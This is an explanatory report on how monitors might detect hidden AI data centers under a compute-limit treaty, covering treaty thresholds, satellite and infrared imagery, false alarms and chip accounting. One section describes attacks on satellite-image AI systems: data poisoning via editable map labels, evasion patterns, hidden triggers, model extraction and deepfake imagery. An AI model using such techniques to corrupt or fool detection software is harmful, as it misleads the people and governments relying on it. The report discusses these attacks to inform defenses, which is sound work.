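# AI-assisted intelligence analysis and false alarms in monitoring limits on AI computing power

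## What would a limit on AI computing power require monitors to find?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. For the most advanced systems, nearly all of it comes from specialized chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. In recent years some researchers and campaigners have proposed that states agree to limit compute, roughly as earlier treaties limited missiles and nuclear tests. No such limit is in force. If one were, each party would want to check that the others were complying, partly by searching for undeclared data centers. Software would probably do most of the searching, and some of the sites it flagged would not violate the limit.

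### Why compute, and how much of it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offer a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) could wipe out humanity. The treaty is meant to delay such systems until someone knows how to build them safely. It focuses on compute mostly for practical reasons. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and only a few firms can make them. A thousand chips also need a building and a large power supply, so they are harder to hide than an algorithm, which can be sent by email. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same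 chips, but satellite images can't reveal that research.

Some people who do not expect extinction are also interested in some kind of limit. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed the letter that year and found parts of its case hard to measure and the word "pacing" vague. It still recommended that the government start preparing ways to check an agreement.

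Proposals measure computing power as either the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP) or the number of operations a group of chips can perform per second (FLOP/s). Satellite images can show the building that houses the chips, but not the number of operations in a training run. Hardware is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the speed of one H100. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 8,000 American homes.

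*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limits or ways of checking them. Only four specify a level: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. In the table below, "regulated" means the activity needs a license or monitoring. The approximate chip counts come from dividing the computing power by the speed of an H100 chip.

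| Proposal | Training runs: banned above | Training runs: regulated above | Chips: banned above | Chips: regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

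The proposed caps on training differ by a factor of a thousand. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much. The differences matter even more to monitors searching for buildings. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two AI servers, which would fit in a back room. A site at Aguirre's upper limit would draw roughly 100 megawatts. A monitoring system that could find every site that large might be nearly useless for finding the smaller ones, and satellite imagery becomes unreliable somewhere below 10 megawatts.

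The level of the cap also determines how quickly monitors would have to work. Suppose a violator's chips run at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run. Then 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ operations in about three days, and 1,000 would take a month. To pass 10²⁷, 10,000 chips would need nearly eight years, and 100,000 would need between nine and ten months.

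These figures feed into breakout time, the time a violator needs to go from starting to cheat to gaining a dangerous capability. The term comes from nuclear nonproliferation, where analysts can estimate it from a stock of uranium and a number of centrifuges. The estimate is much less certain for AI. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and they set their cap low for that reason. Passing the cap and gaining a dangerous capability are therefore separate events, possibly far apart. Better algorithms also shorten the breakout time for a given number of chips, so a cap that gave monitors a year when states signed it might later give them only a few weeks.

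### Declared sites and hidden ones

Checking a data center that a government has declared differs from finding one it has hidden. At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are. They can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to check it against the operator's report. If doubts remain, they can insist that the operator switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a regime to hold up even under a low cap, because it monitors each chip. They are similarly hopeful about tracking new chips from the factory, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced AI chips and three firms make the memory they need.

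Finding undeclared sites is harder than monitoring declared ones, and it is the subject of the rest of this report. Covert compute means AI chips or data centers that a state should have declared under an agreement but has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as caps fall, enforcement is likely to fail first at finding covert compute, because small sites look like ordinary buildings, of which there are a great many. Good monitoring of declared sites can't make up for that, because it would cover only the compute that each state had chosen to show.

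The research group Epoch AI has located large facilities holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for big sites, so intelligence agencies presumably know more. The figure gives some idea of where a search would start, but it is little evidence of how much anyone is hiding now, when there is no limit to evade.

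If every new chip went straight into a monitored facility, Koopmanschap and Barten point out, monitors would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. But a suspicious government would have to trust the tracking before it stopped looking for others, and the US and China seem unlikely to trust it early on. Monitoring would also depend heavily on intelligence agencies, the Institute for Progress expects, because the devices that would verify declared sites are immature and, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It recommends that US agencies build up their own ability to locate foreign compute through satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip supply. Arms-control specialists use the term "national technical means" for the satellites and other tools that a state operates without the other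 side's cooperation.

### From raw data to accusation

In such a system, a satellite might photograph a small building with unusually large cooling equipment in an industrial district. A program compares the image with earlier ones and with known data centers, gives the building a high score, and raises an alert (a flag that a site, shipment or power load looks suspicious). An analyst then checks the alert against building permits, electricity records and other available evidence, and writes an assessment, perhaps that the site is "probably" an undeclared data center. A minister or president reads the assessment, or more likely a summary of it, and decides whether to believe it and what to do. The options include requesting a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at another party's request) and making an accusation (a public or diplomatic charge that the other state has violated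 the agreement).

Mistakes can enter at each step and seem more certain as they are passed up to decision-makers. The program's score might mean only that the building resembles data centers in its training images. Once a briefing has turned that score into "probably", the reader may have no way to find out what the program measured. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when monitors detect a violation and leaves open what should trigger a response, but much of the danger of a false alarm arises between the alert and the decision.

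For the software itself, each site it examines can turn out in four ways.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Site holds covert compute | True positive | False negative (a missed violation) |
| Site is innocent | False positive | True negative |

The detection rate is the share of real violations (the top row) that the software flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases (the bottom row) that it flags. A program that flags 9 of 10 hidden data centers and 20 of 1,000 innocent buildings has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. An official can't tell from these two rates alone how likely a given alert is to be correct. That likelihood, called the precision, also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common violations are among the cases examined.

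Designers can usually trade missed sites against false alarms. Detection software tends to produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more hidden sites but also flags more innocent ones. Breakout time affects that choice. If a violator needs nine months, monitors can set the threshold fairly high, wait for another satellite pass, and ask a few questions. If the violator needs only three days, a missed site could be a disaster, and monitors may not get a second look. This pushes them toward a worst-case reading, in which they treat ambiguous evidence as a violation.

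### How much of the search machines already do

People could in principle do all of this by eye, as they did for most of the Cold War, but the volume of material would make it difficult. Sensors now collect more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War effort processed in a year, according to *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), which the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, published in August. Shelby Pierson, who wrote in a personal capacity, is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the US government. A search for compute would also take in shipping documents and electricity records. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

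US agencies have automated surprisingly little of their image analysis. Pierson reports that, as of January 2026, analysts still mostly scanned images, picked out objects and judged changes by hand. Attempts at automation go back to the Cold War, but the programs of the 1980s and 1990s failed too easily when weather, light or terrain changed. The main exception is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than anyone could watch it. Maven's software picked out vehicles and equipment. Pierson thinks it succeeded because it took on one narrow task within work analysts already did.

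Pierson blames institutions for the slow spread since then. Classification rules keep developers away from the images they need for training. Procurement procedures approve a program once and then freeze it. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgments, so they prefer to check everything themselves and treat the machine's output as advice. There is also little agreed doctrine on how to use a program's confidence score, or on how its errors affect a finished report. This last gap may be the most serious for monitoring a compute cap, because it affects how analysts turn an alert into an assessment.

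Pierson proposes that machines do the first pass by default, leaving interpretation and decisions to people. The paper is an argument for faster adoption, written with war in mind, and Pierson bases the claim that the technology is "mature" on its ability to detect changes and follow objects such as ships and vehicles. Such a program could plausibly notice a new building near a substation, but telling whether the building contains AI chips or a bank's servers requires a finer distinction. Pierson acknowledges a similar problem with weapons. Telling a tank from a truck is often enough for general analysis, but telling one model of tank from another takes carefully labeled images that are hard to obtain and keep current.

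Pierson reads open sources as showing that China has gone further in making automated detection routine, especially for tracking ships and construction in the South China Sea. If so, the two states that matter most to a compute agreement could end up using software to search each other's territory, with quite different practices for human review.

### Where diplomacy stands

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to a cap. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. China confirmed both (ABC News, *China and the US agree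 to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In mid-November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share methods of testing models and needed to avoid misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. A day later Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) reported an agreement with Xi to work out joint safety measures. Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions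 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether accusing another state of hiding a data center would count as a military decision.

The incident channel is the closest thing the two sides have to a way of raising such a suspicion before it becomes public. But when the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

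## How well can software find an undeclared data center in satellite images?

Satellites can photograph another state's territory without permission, so a search for secret data centers would probably begin with their images. In a 2025 test, a program recognized every data center that drew more than 10 megawatts but missed all the smaller ones. The test did not include any data centers that someone was trying to hide.

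### How the programs work

An image classifier sorts pictures into categories. To search a region, the program cuts the images into square tiles. Each tile is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers recording brightness in different colors. A neural network turns these numbers into a shorter list, called features, which capture patterns such as straight edges, rows of boxes or clusters of circles. The program multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, which determines whether it raises an alert.

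The weights come from training on tiles that developers have labeled "data center" or "something else". The program adjusts its weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test it on tiles that were not used in training.

Results depend heavily on which images are labeled "something else." *Signal from Space* (2026) describes a detector for schools in Lesotho. Its developers had 200 image tiles for training, 93 for tuning and 129 for the final test, each covering a square about 300 meters across. For the "something else" tiles, they deliberately chose buildings that resemble schools from above, such as hospitals and shops, and used only places in built-up areas. If they had used empty fields instead, the program could have scored well by learning to recognize any large building. A data center classifier has the same problem with warehouses and factories.

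Large AI data centers are rare, so there are few images of them to train software on. Developers can work around this by starting with a network that has already learned general visual patterns from other images. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) uses such a network to extract features and trains only a simple classifier on them.

A change detector lines up images of the same place from different dates so that each pixel covers the same ground, then compares them. It can label the land cover in each image (vegetation, bare soil, buildings) and flag places where the label has changed. Alternatively, it can compute the list of features for each date and subtract one from the other, where a large difference suggests a change on the ground. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, reports that subtracting 2018 features from 2024 ones in AlphaEarth,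 a Google model of the Earth's surface, reveals construction. It also describes a possible next step, in which an analyst would type a description of a site and the program would search the globe for matches.

Detailed images are expensive, so the two kinds of program could work together. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel is 10 meters wide. A building of 2,000 square meters, which can hold 10,000 H100s, covers about 20 pixels. That may be enough to notice that someone has cleared land and put up a roof, but it is far too coarse to show cooling equipment. Commercial images with pixels of half a meter or less cost at least $15 per square kilometer, so one pass over a country the size of China would cost more than $140 million. Monitors could use the free images to find new construction and buy or take detailed ones only where something had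 changed. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites, but those can't photograph everywhere in detail every day either.

A new data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so monitors would have plenty of time to notice a large one being built. But change detection could miss a violator who put chips into an existing building or finished the site before the agreement began.

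### What a data center looks like from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories. The first is cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The second is a row of backup generators, which look like long thin boxes without fans. The third is an electrical substation, which in the United States is typically a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

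The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit known for tracking nuclear weapons through open sources, published a fuller guide in 2026. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The main halls at these sites tend to have large, flat, pale roofs. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, have big circular fan openings and stand in clusters. Air-cooled chillers are smaller boxes with grids of small fans, which show up clearly only in images sharper than 30 centimeters per pixel. On-site gas turbines have round exhaust stacks.

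None of these features is guaranteed. Operators often put water-cooled chillers indoors. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and often in China, the substation is inside a building. The power plant may be many kilometers away. The guide is also based mainly on American sites, so a program trained on similar examples might do worse in the countries that American monitors would want to search. A substation next to a building may not supply it, so a warehouse could seem to have one of the three features because of a neighbor's substation.

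### Clymer's test

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a classifier for data centers in 2025. It is the main evidence for the common claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognized every facility in its test above that level. It missed the only four facilities below that level, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster.

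Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many large facilities were in the test, and a perfect score is stronger evidence if there were more of them. If there were ten, a program with a true detection rate of only 74% would still have had a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all. If there were a hundred, the same would be true of a program with a 97% detection rate. The result for small sites is even less certain, since a program that could find half of them would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The test also included no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the 10-megawatt threshold reflects that gap in the data as much as the program's failures.

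The paper also doesn't report how many innocent buildings the classifier flagged. This is a serious gap, because a program can achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging every building with machinery on its roof. We therefore can't use this test to estimate how many alerts a worldwide search would produce.

The sample probably also has some selection bias. Researchers can only test a classifier on data centers they know about, and they often know about them because the owners announced them or because the sites are conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open analysis, and note that more effort, or an intelligence agency's tools, might find smaller sites.

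### Why smaller sites look ordinary

The result makes physical sense. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building that draws 10 megawatts has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten use manufacturers' designs to show that the cooling equipment changes with the data center's size.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Where else it is common |
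|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Arrays of tall cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers: long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | A few outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

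The clue to a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is that its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. The chips fit into a building less than a third the size of a soccer field, but need cooling towers that normally serve far bigger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Cooling towers become economical only at around 5 to 10 megawatts, so this clue disappears at 1,000 H100-equivalents, where the site has the same chillers as a supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents has much the same air conditioning as any shop or office.

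Better software might lower the limit somewhat. Clymer's program dates from 2025, and image-reading models have improved a lot since. A newer program might notice combinations of small clues, such as many chillers and hardly any parking. But if two buildings have identical exteriors, no program can tell them apart from an image of the outside.

Large data centers can also lack visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that the standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a violator might accept the inefficiency. It might also put 10,000 chips inside a big factory that would have cooling towers anyway, so the cooling would not look out of place, or spread them among ten buildings that each look like a 1-megawatt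 site. Epoch counts nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center, using about 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb. A classifier that scores one tile at a time can't link buildings this way. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its compute, monitors can't rule out sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be hard to conceal.

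### Finding a site and watching a known one

Epoch AI probably has the best public record of locating AI data centers. It learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and its staff then search satellite images for the exact location. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county by eye, noticed a large area of cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Occasionally they find sites they weren't looking for, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for a nearby Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio.

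Epoch's search for data centers has worked well. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported is out of date. But the database mostly covers American sites, and Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts may be too obscure to appear in its sources. A hidden data center would have no press release and probably no public permit.

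Once Epoch has found a site, it estimates the power from the cooling equipment. Staff count the units and fans and measure their size. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. The calculation is then:

- power for computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other sources
- power for the whole site = power for computing equipment × 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or × 1.4 for most others

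At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch's staff counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and its model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity shown in a permit. Estimates should not be expected to match this closely in general. Specifications suggest that the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but this is a weak test because Epoch had used the same cases to adjust the model. Epoch's further analysis suggests that a power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

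Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's staff first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They realized that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later found the cause. A more plausible wrong estimate might have gone unnoticed, particularly at a secret site with no permits to check it against.

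The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report includes two case studies, both of sites whose locations were public. One is a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In May 2024, before any announcement, an image showed two fenced construction yards and white storage units. A change detector might have flagged the activity, but nothing visible marked it as a future data center. Khazna announced the project on October 15 and said work had begun. A free Sentinel-2 image from the previous day confirmed this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground.

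The images also cast doubt on Khazna's announcement on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 showed that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel framing was only nearing completion in August. The report suggests that the company was being optimistic or wanted to appear ahead of schedule, but notes that it may have meant something else by "steel structures". In a compute agreement, a similar mismatch between a declaration and an image could look like deliberate deception even if the cause was loose wording or rushed publicity.

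The other case is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that runs xAI's supercomputer. The analyst identified cooling towers, chillers, generators, turbines and three substations. The local utility had published the expected capacity of one large substation, 150 megawatts, and the analyst inferred that another of about the same size would supply the same amount. This was broadly right. Epoch's cooling method gave 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site, compared with a published figure of about 300.

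That range is good enough to show that Colossus is enormous, but it would be much less useful for enforcing a cap. At roughly 1 megawatt per 1,000 chips, the difference between 200 and 500 megawatts corresponds to 300,000 H100s, which is 30 times the number that *A Narrow Path* would ban. Someone could add a prohibited cluster to a site like Colossus and its power use could still fall within the estimated range, so a state would need inspectors to rule out a hidden cluster.

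In April 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although the company's permits covered 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and 12 were visible that October. The turbines were easy to count because they were outdoors, and the permits gave a number to compare the count with. A cap on chips would also give a number, but the chips are indoors, where overhead images don't show them.

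The federation concludes that optical images are much better for following construction at known sites than for finding unknown data centers. Even very large data centers may look too generic to identify without some prior knowledge of their location, and their exteriors change little once they are finished. The report describes automatic detection as still mostly conceptual, since it would need many training images and a reliable way to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

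The federation's view and the claim that satellites reliably find anything above 10 megawatts answer different questions, though they seem to conflict. Clymer measured whether a program recognizes a data center when shown one. The federation's analyst was considering whether anyone could pick out an unknown data center among all the other buildings in a country. A program could be very good at recognizing data centers and still overwhelm analysts with false alerts when searching a whole country. However, the federation's view comes from professional experience and two case studies, not from a test of search software, so it doesn't show that such a search would fail.

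Nuclear monitoring offers at least one encouraging precedent. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026), by Matt Korda, who tracks nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how open-source researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. The discovery shows that people can find large undeclared facilities in a closed country using public images. However, a field of missile silos is a more unusual sight than a large air-conditioned building such as a data center.

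### Heat

Infrared cameras record heat, which a working data center can't avoid producing. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a steady temperature could be a clue, because chips run constantly and a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, while an office warms up and cools down.

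Other industries produce steady heat too. *FusionNet* (2025) uses that heat to recognize cement plants in Landsat 8 satellite images. The heat stood out best in winter, especially in January, and its persistence helped the program tell a cement plant from a short-lived hot spot. A program that looked only for steady heat would flag cement plants along with data centers. An analyst could quickly dismiss a cement plant from an ordinary photograph, but some other sources of steady heat would be harder to recognize.

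Resolution has been another obstacle. A thermal pixel from Landsat 8 is 100 meters wide, so a 2,000-square-meter building fills only a fifth of it and its heat blends with that of its surroundings. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, can produce images with 3.5-meter pixels, so the same building would cover more than 160 of them. The Federation of American Scientists expects images this sharp to show warm roofs, chillers and substations, but leaves testing this to future research.

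Infrared may be more useful for dismissing alerts than for raising them. If a suspicious building has a large flat roof and boxes along the side but stays cold for weeks, it is probably a warehouse, or a data center that isn't running. If it stays warm, it could still have any of several innocent uses. Epoch already uses thermal images from drones to check whether data centers have started operating, but a state hiding a data center would not allow those flights.

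### What no image shows

Warehouses are the buildings most often confused with data centers in optical images, because they also have large, pale, flat roofs. The Federation of American Scientists' rule is that a big building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is likely to be a warehouse. The rule works less well for refrigerated warehouses, which, like data centers, need substantial cooling equipment.

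Cryptocurrency mines are harder to tell apart from AI data centers. They hold thousands of specialized chips that run day and night, so they need electrical equipment and cooling on a similar scale. Some American mines draw hundreds of megawatts. Infrared doesn't help much, because mining chips give off heat just as AI chips do.

Ordinary cloud data centers, which store files and run websites, are even harder to tell apart from AI data centers, and Scher and Thiergart think satellites probably can't do it at all. Both kinds have cooling equipment, generators and a substation. AI chips use more power per square meter, so an AI site tends to have more cooling for its size, but the ranges overlap and the same campus may contain both kinds. Software could therefore correctly identify a building as an undeclared data center when there is no violation.

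Epoch's method for estimating chip numbers relies heavily on outside information. To convert a data center's power into a chip count, Epoch's staff have to know which chips are inside. They usually infer this from the owner and the date, because they know roughly which chips each big company was buying at the time. Monitors would not know who owned a hidden site or what chips the owner had bought. Even a perfect count would not show what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a new model, which a treaty might forbid, or answer questions from users of an old one, which it might allow.

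Images are therefore mainly useful for deciding where to look next. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), expect satellite and infrared images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, already uses satellite images to test what governments have told it and to plan visits.

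### Underwater and underground

Some people have suggested that a state could put its data center where satellites can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and the main problem would be repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and many common faults need someone to unplug a part or clean a cable.

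Satellites would probably not detect an underwater cluster once it was running. Optical light and radar don't reach it, and in most coastal waters the current would spread the heat too thinly to notice. But only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the necessary power cables. Monitors could watch those ships and the shipyards that build the pressure vessels.

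Teague and colleagues judge that an underground site, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, would be a much easier way to cheat, and technicians can walk into either. An underground site produces excavated rock and waste heat, and intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, though a state could disguise the digging as mining. A data center disguised as a factory needs no unusual construction. Searching for one would also produce the most false alerts, because monitors would have to suspect ordinary factories.

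### Could someone cause a false alarm on purpose?

So far the mistakes have been accidental. A third country that wanted to set the United States and China against each other, or a group that wanted the agreement to fail, might try to cause one deliberately. The monitored state might also do so if it expected a few embarrassing false accusations to make the other side's monitors less credible.

Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists four threats to AI systems that analyze satellite images in *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025). Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a program learns from, and model evasion means altering what the program sees so that it gives the wrong answer. In data inference, an attacker works out what was in the training data. In model extraction, the attacker copies the program, which would be useful for rehearsing the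 other attacks. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2026, cites experiments on hidden triggers in programs trained on satellite images and on patterns that can be put on real objects to fool aerial object detectors.

Much of this research is about hiding things from software, for example by camouflaging a vehicle. Causing a false alarm means making something innocent look suspicious, which could be easier or harder than hiding something, depending on the method.

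A physical decoy is probably the least attractive option for an outsider. To resemble a 10-megawatt site, it would have to give off heat and have convincing cooling towers, generators and a substation, all built on another state's territory. The monitored state could build one more easily, but doing so would invite an inspection. A decoy of a small site would be cheap, but small sites are so hard to distinguish in satellite images that it might not raise an alert.

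Corrupted training data would be harder to notice. Developers of satellite-image software often take their labels from OpenStreetMap, a public map that anyone can edit. *Signal from Space* used it for look-alike buildings, and *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) used it to train a worldwide detector of solar and wind farms. An intelligence agency could make its own labels, although the classification rules that Pierson describes may push developers toward public data. An attacker would need to know a lot about the software to incriminate one particular building, but less to make it less accurate overall, which could still produce false alerts.

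Fabricated satellite images have become very easy to make. On July 30, 2026, Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users alter a satellite image of a place by typing what they wanted to see there. Korda describes using it to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). Within hours, other researchers made fake images of bomb craters and nuclear power plants. Google said that it blocked harmful topics and that an invisible watermark would let people check whether an image was generated, but researchers quickly showed that the check was unreliable. Google temporarily withdrew the feature the day after launching it and promised stronger safeguards. A fake row of data center cooling towers would presumably have been no harder to make than a silo, and would have looked much less like a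 harmful topic.

Korda doesn't expect such images to start wars by themselves or to affect military targeting, but fears that they could cause panic and quickly sway public opinion. The same seems true for a compute agreement. A government with its own satellites has no reason to feed pictures from social media into its detection software, and it can photograph the place again. Governments without satellites, journalists and independent researchers depend on images from companies, so they are easier to fool. They can ask a different company for a picture of the same place, but clouds may delay it for days, and under a low cap the breakout time might be no longer than that. Meanwhile, a minister may face questions in parliament about an image that the intelligence agency has not yet checked.

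Software can help spot manipulated satellite images. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organization, published *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect such images and identify the type of manipulation. Jingjie He recommends broader defenses: controlling access to data and models, making the programs more robust, monitoring the satellite systems better, training their users, adapting risk management as threats change, and planning for failures.

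Convincing fakes also help a state that is cheating. If monitors published a genuine image of its hidden data center, the state could claim that the image was AI-generated, or release a fake one showing an empty field. Monitors could respond by publishing the original data and the satellite's position, but states that operate spy satellites are often reluctant to reveal how much detail their satellites can capture.

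## What can trade and electricity records reveal, and what innocent activity looks the same?

Buying, shipping and running AI chips all create records. These records can draw attention to a building that looks ordinary from above, and they give a rough idea of how much compute a country might have left out of its declarations. They also have many gaps and oddities that have nothing to do with cheating. When the Chinese province of Zhejiang searched its public bodies for illegal cryptocurrency mining in 2021, nearly half of the bodies where inspectors found mining were victims of malware.

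### Chips made minus chips located

Chip accounting starts with an estimate of how many chips exist and subtracts the ones that monitors have located. The remainder is an upper limit on how many chips anyone could be hiding. It also includes chips that are in transit, in storage or scrapped, chips with unidentified owners, and any errors in the two counts.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this method to Epoch AI's figures on who owns the world's leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company, attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group, and put 3.36 million under "Other". These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work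 could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips, which they treat as the maximum size of the largest hidden cluster. That maximum is 100 times the size of the cluster that *A Narrow Path* would ban, so it would not reassure a nervous government.

The "Other" category is also poor evidence that anyone is hiding anything. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, it includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own models, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch knows of no full breakdown of these owners, but they are mostly ordinary customers about whom public information is incomplete.

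The total is uncertain too. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from the makers' revenue and prices rather than counting them as they leave the factory. It then divides the chips among big customers, largely using analysts' estimates. An error of 1% in the world total would amount to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a larger error, corrected in April 2026. Epoch had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from "Other", which inflated that category by around 1 million H100-equivalents. Monitors who regarded "Other" as suspicious would have been looking for chips that did not exist.

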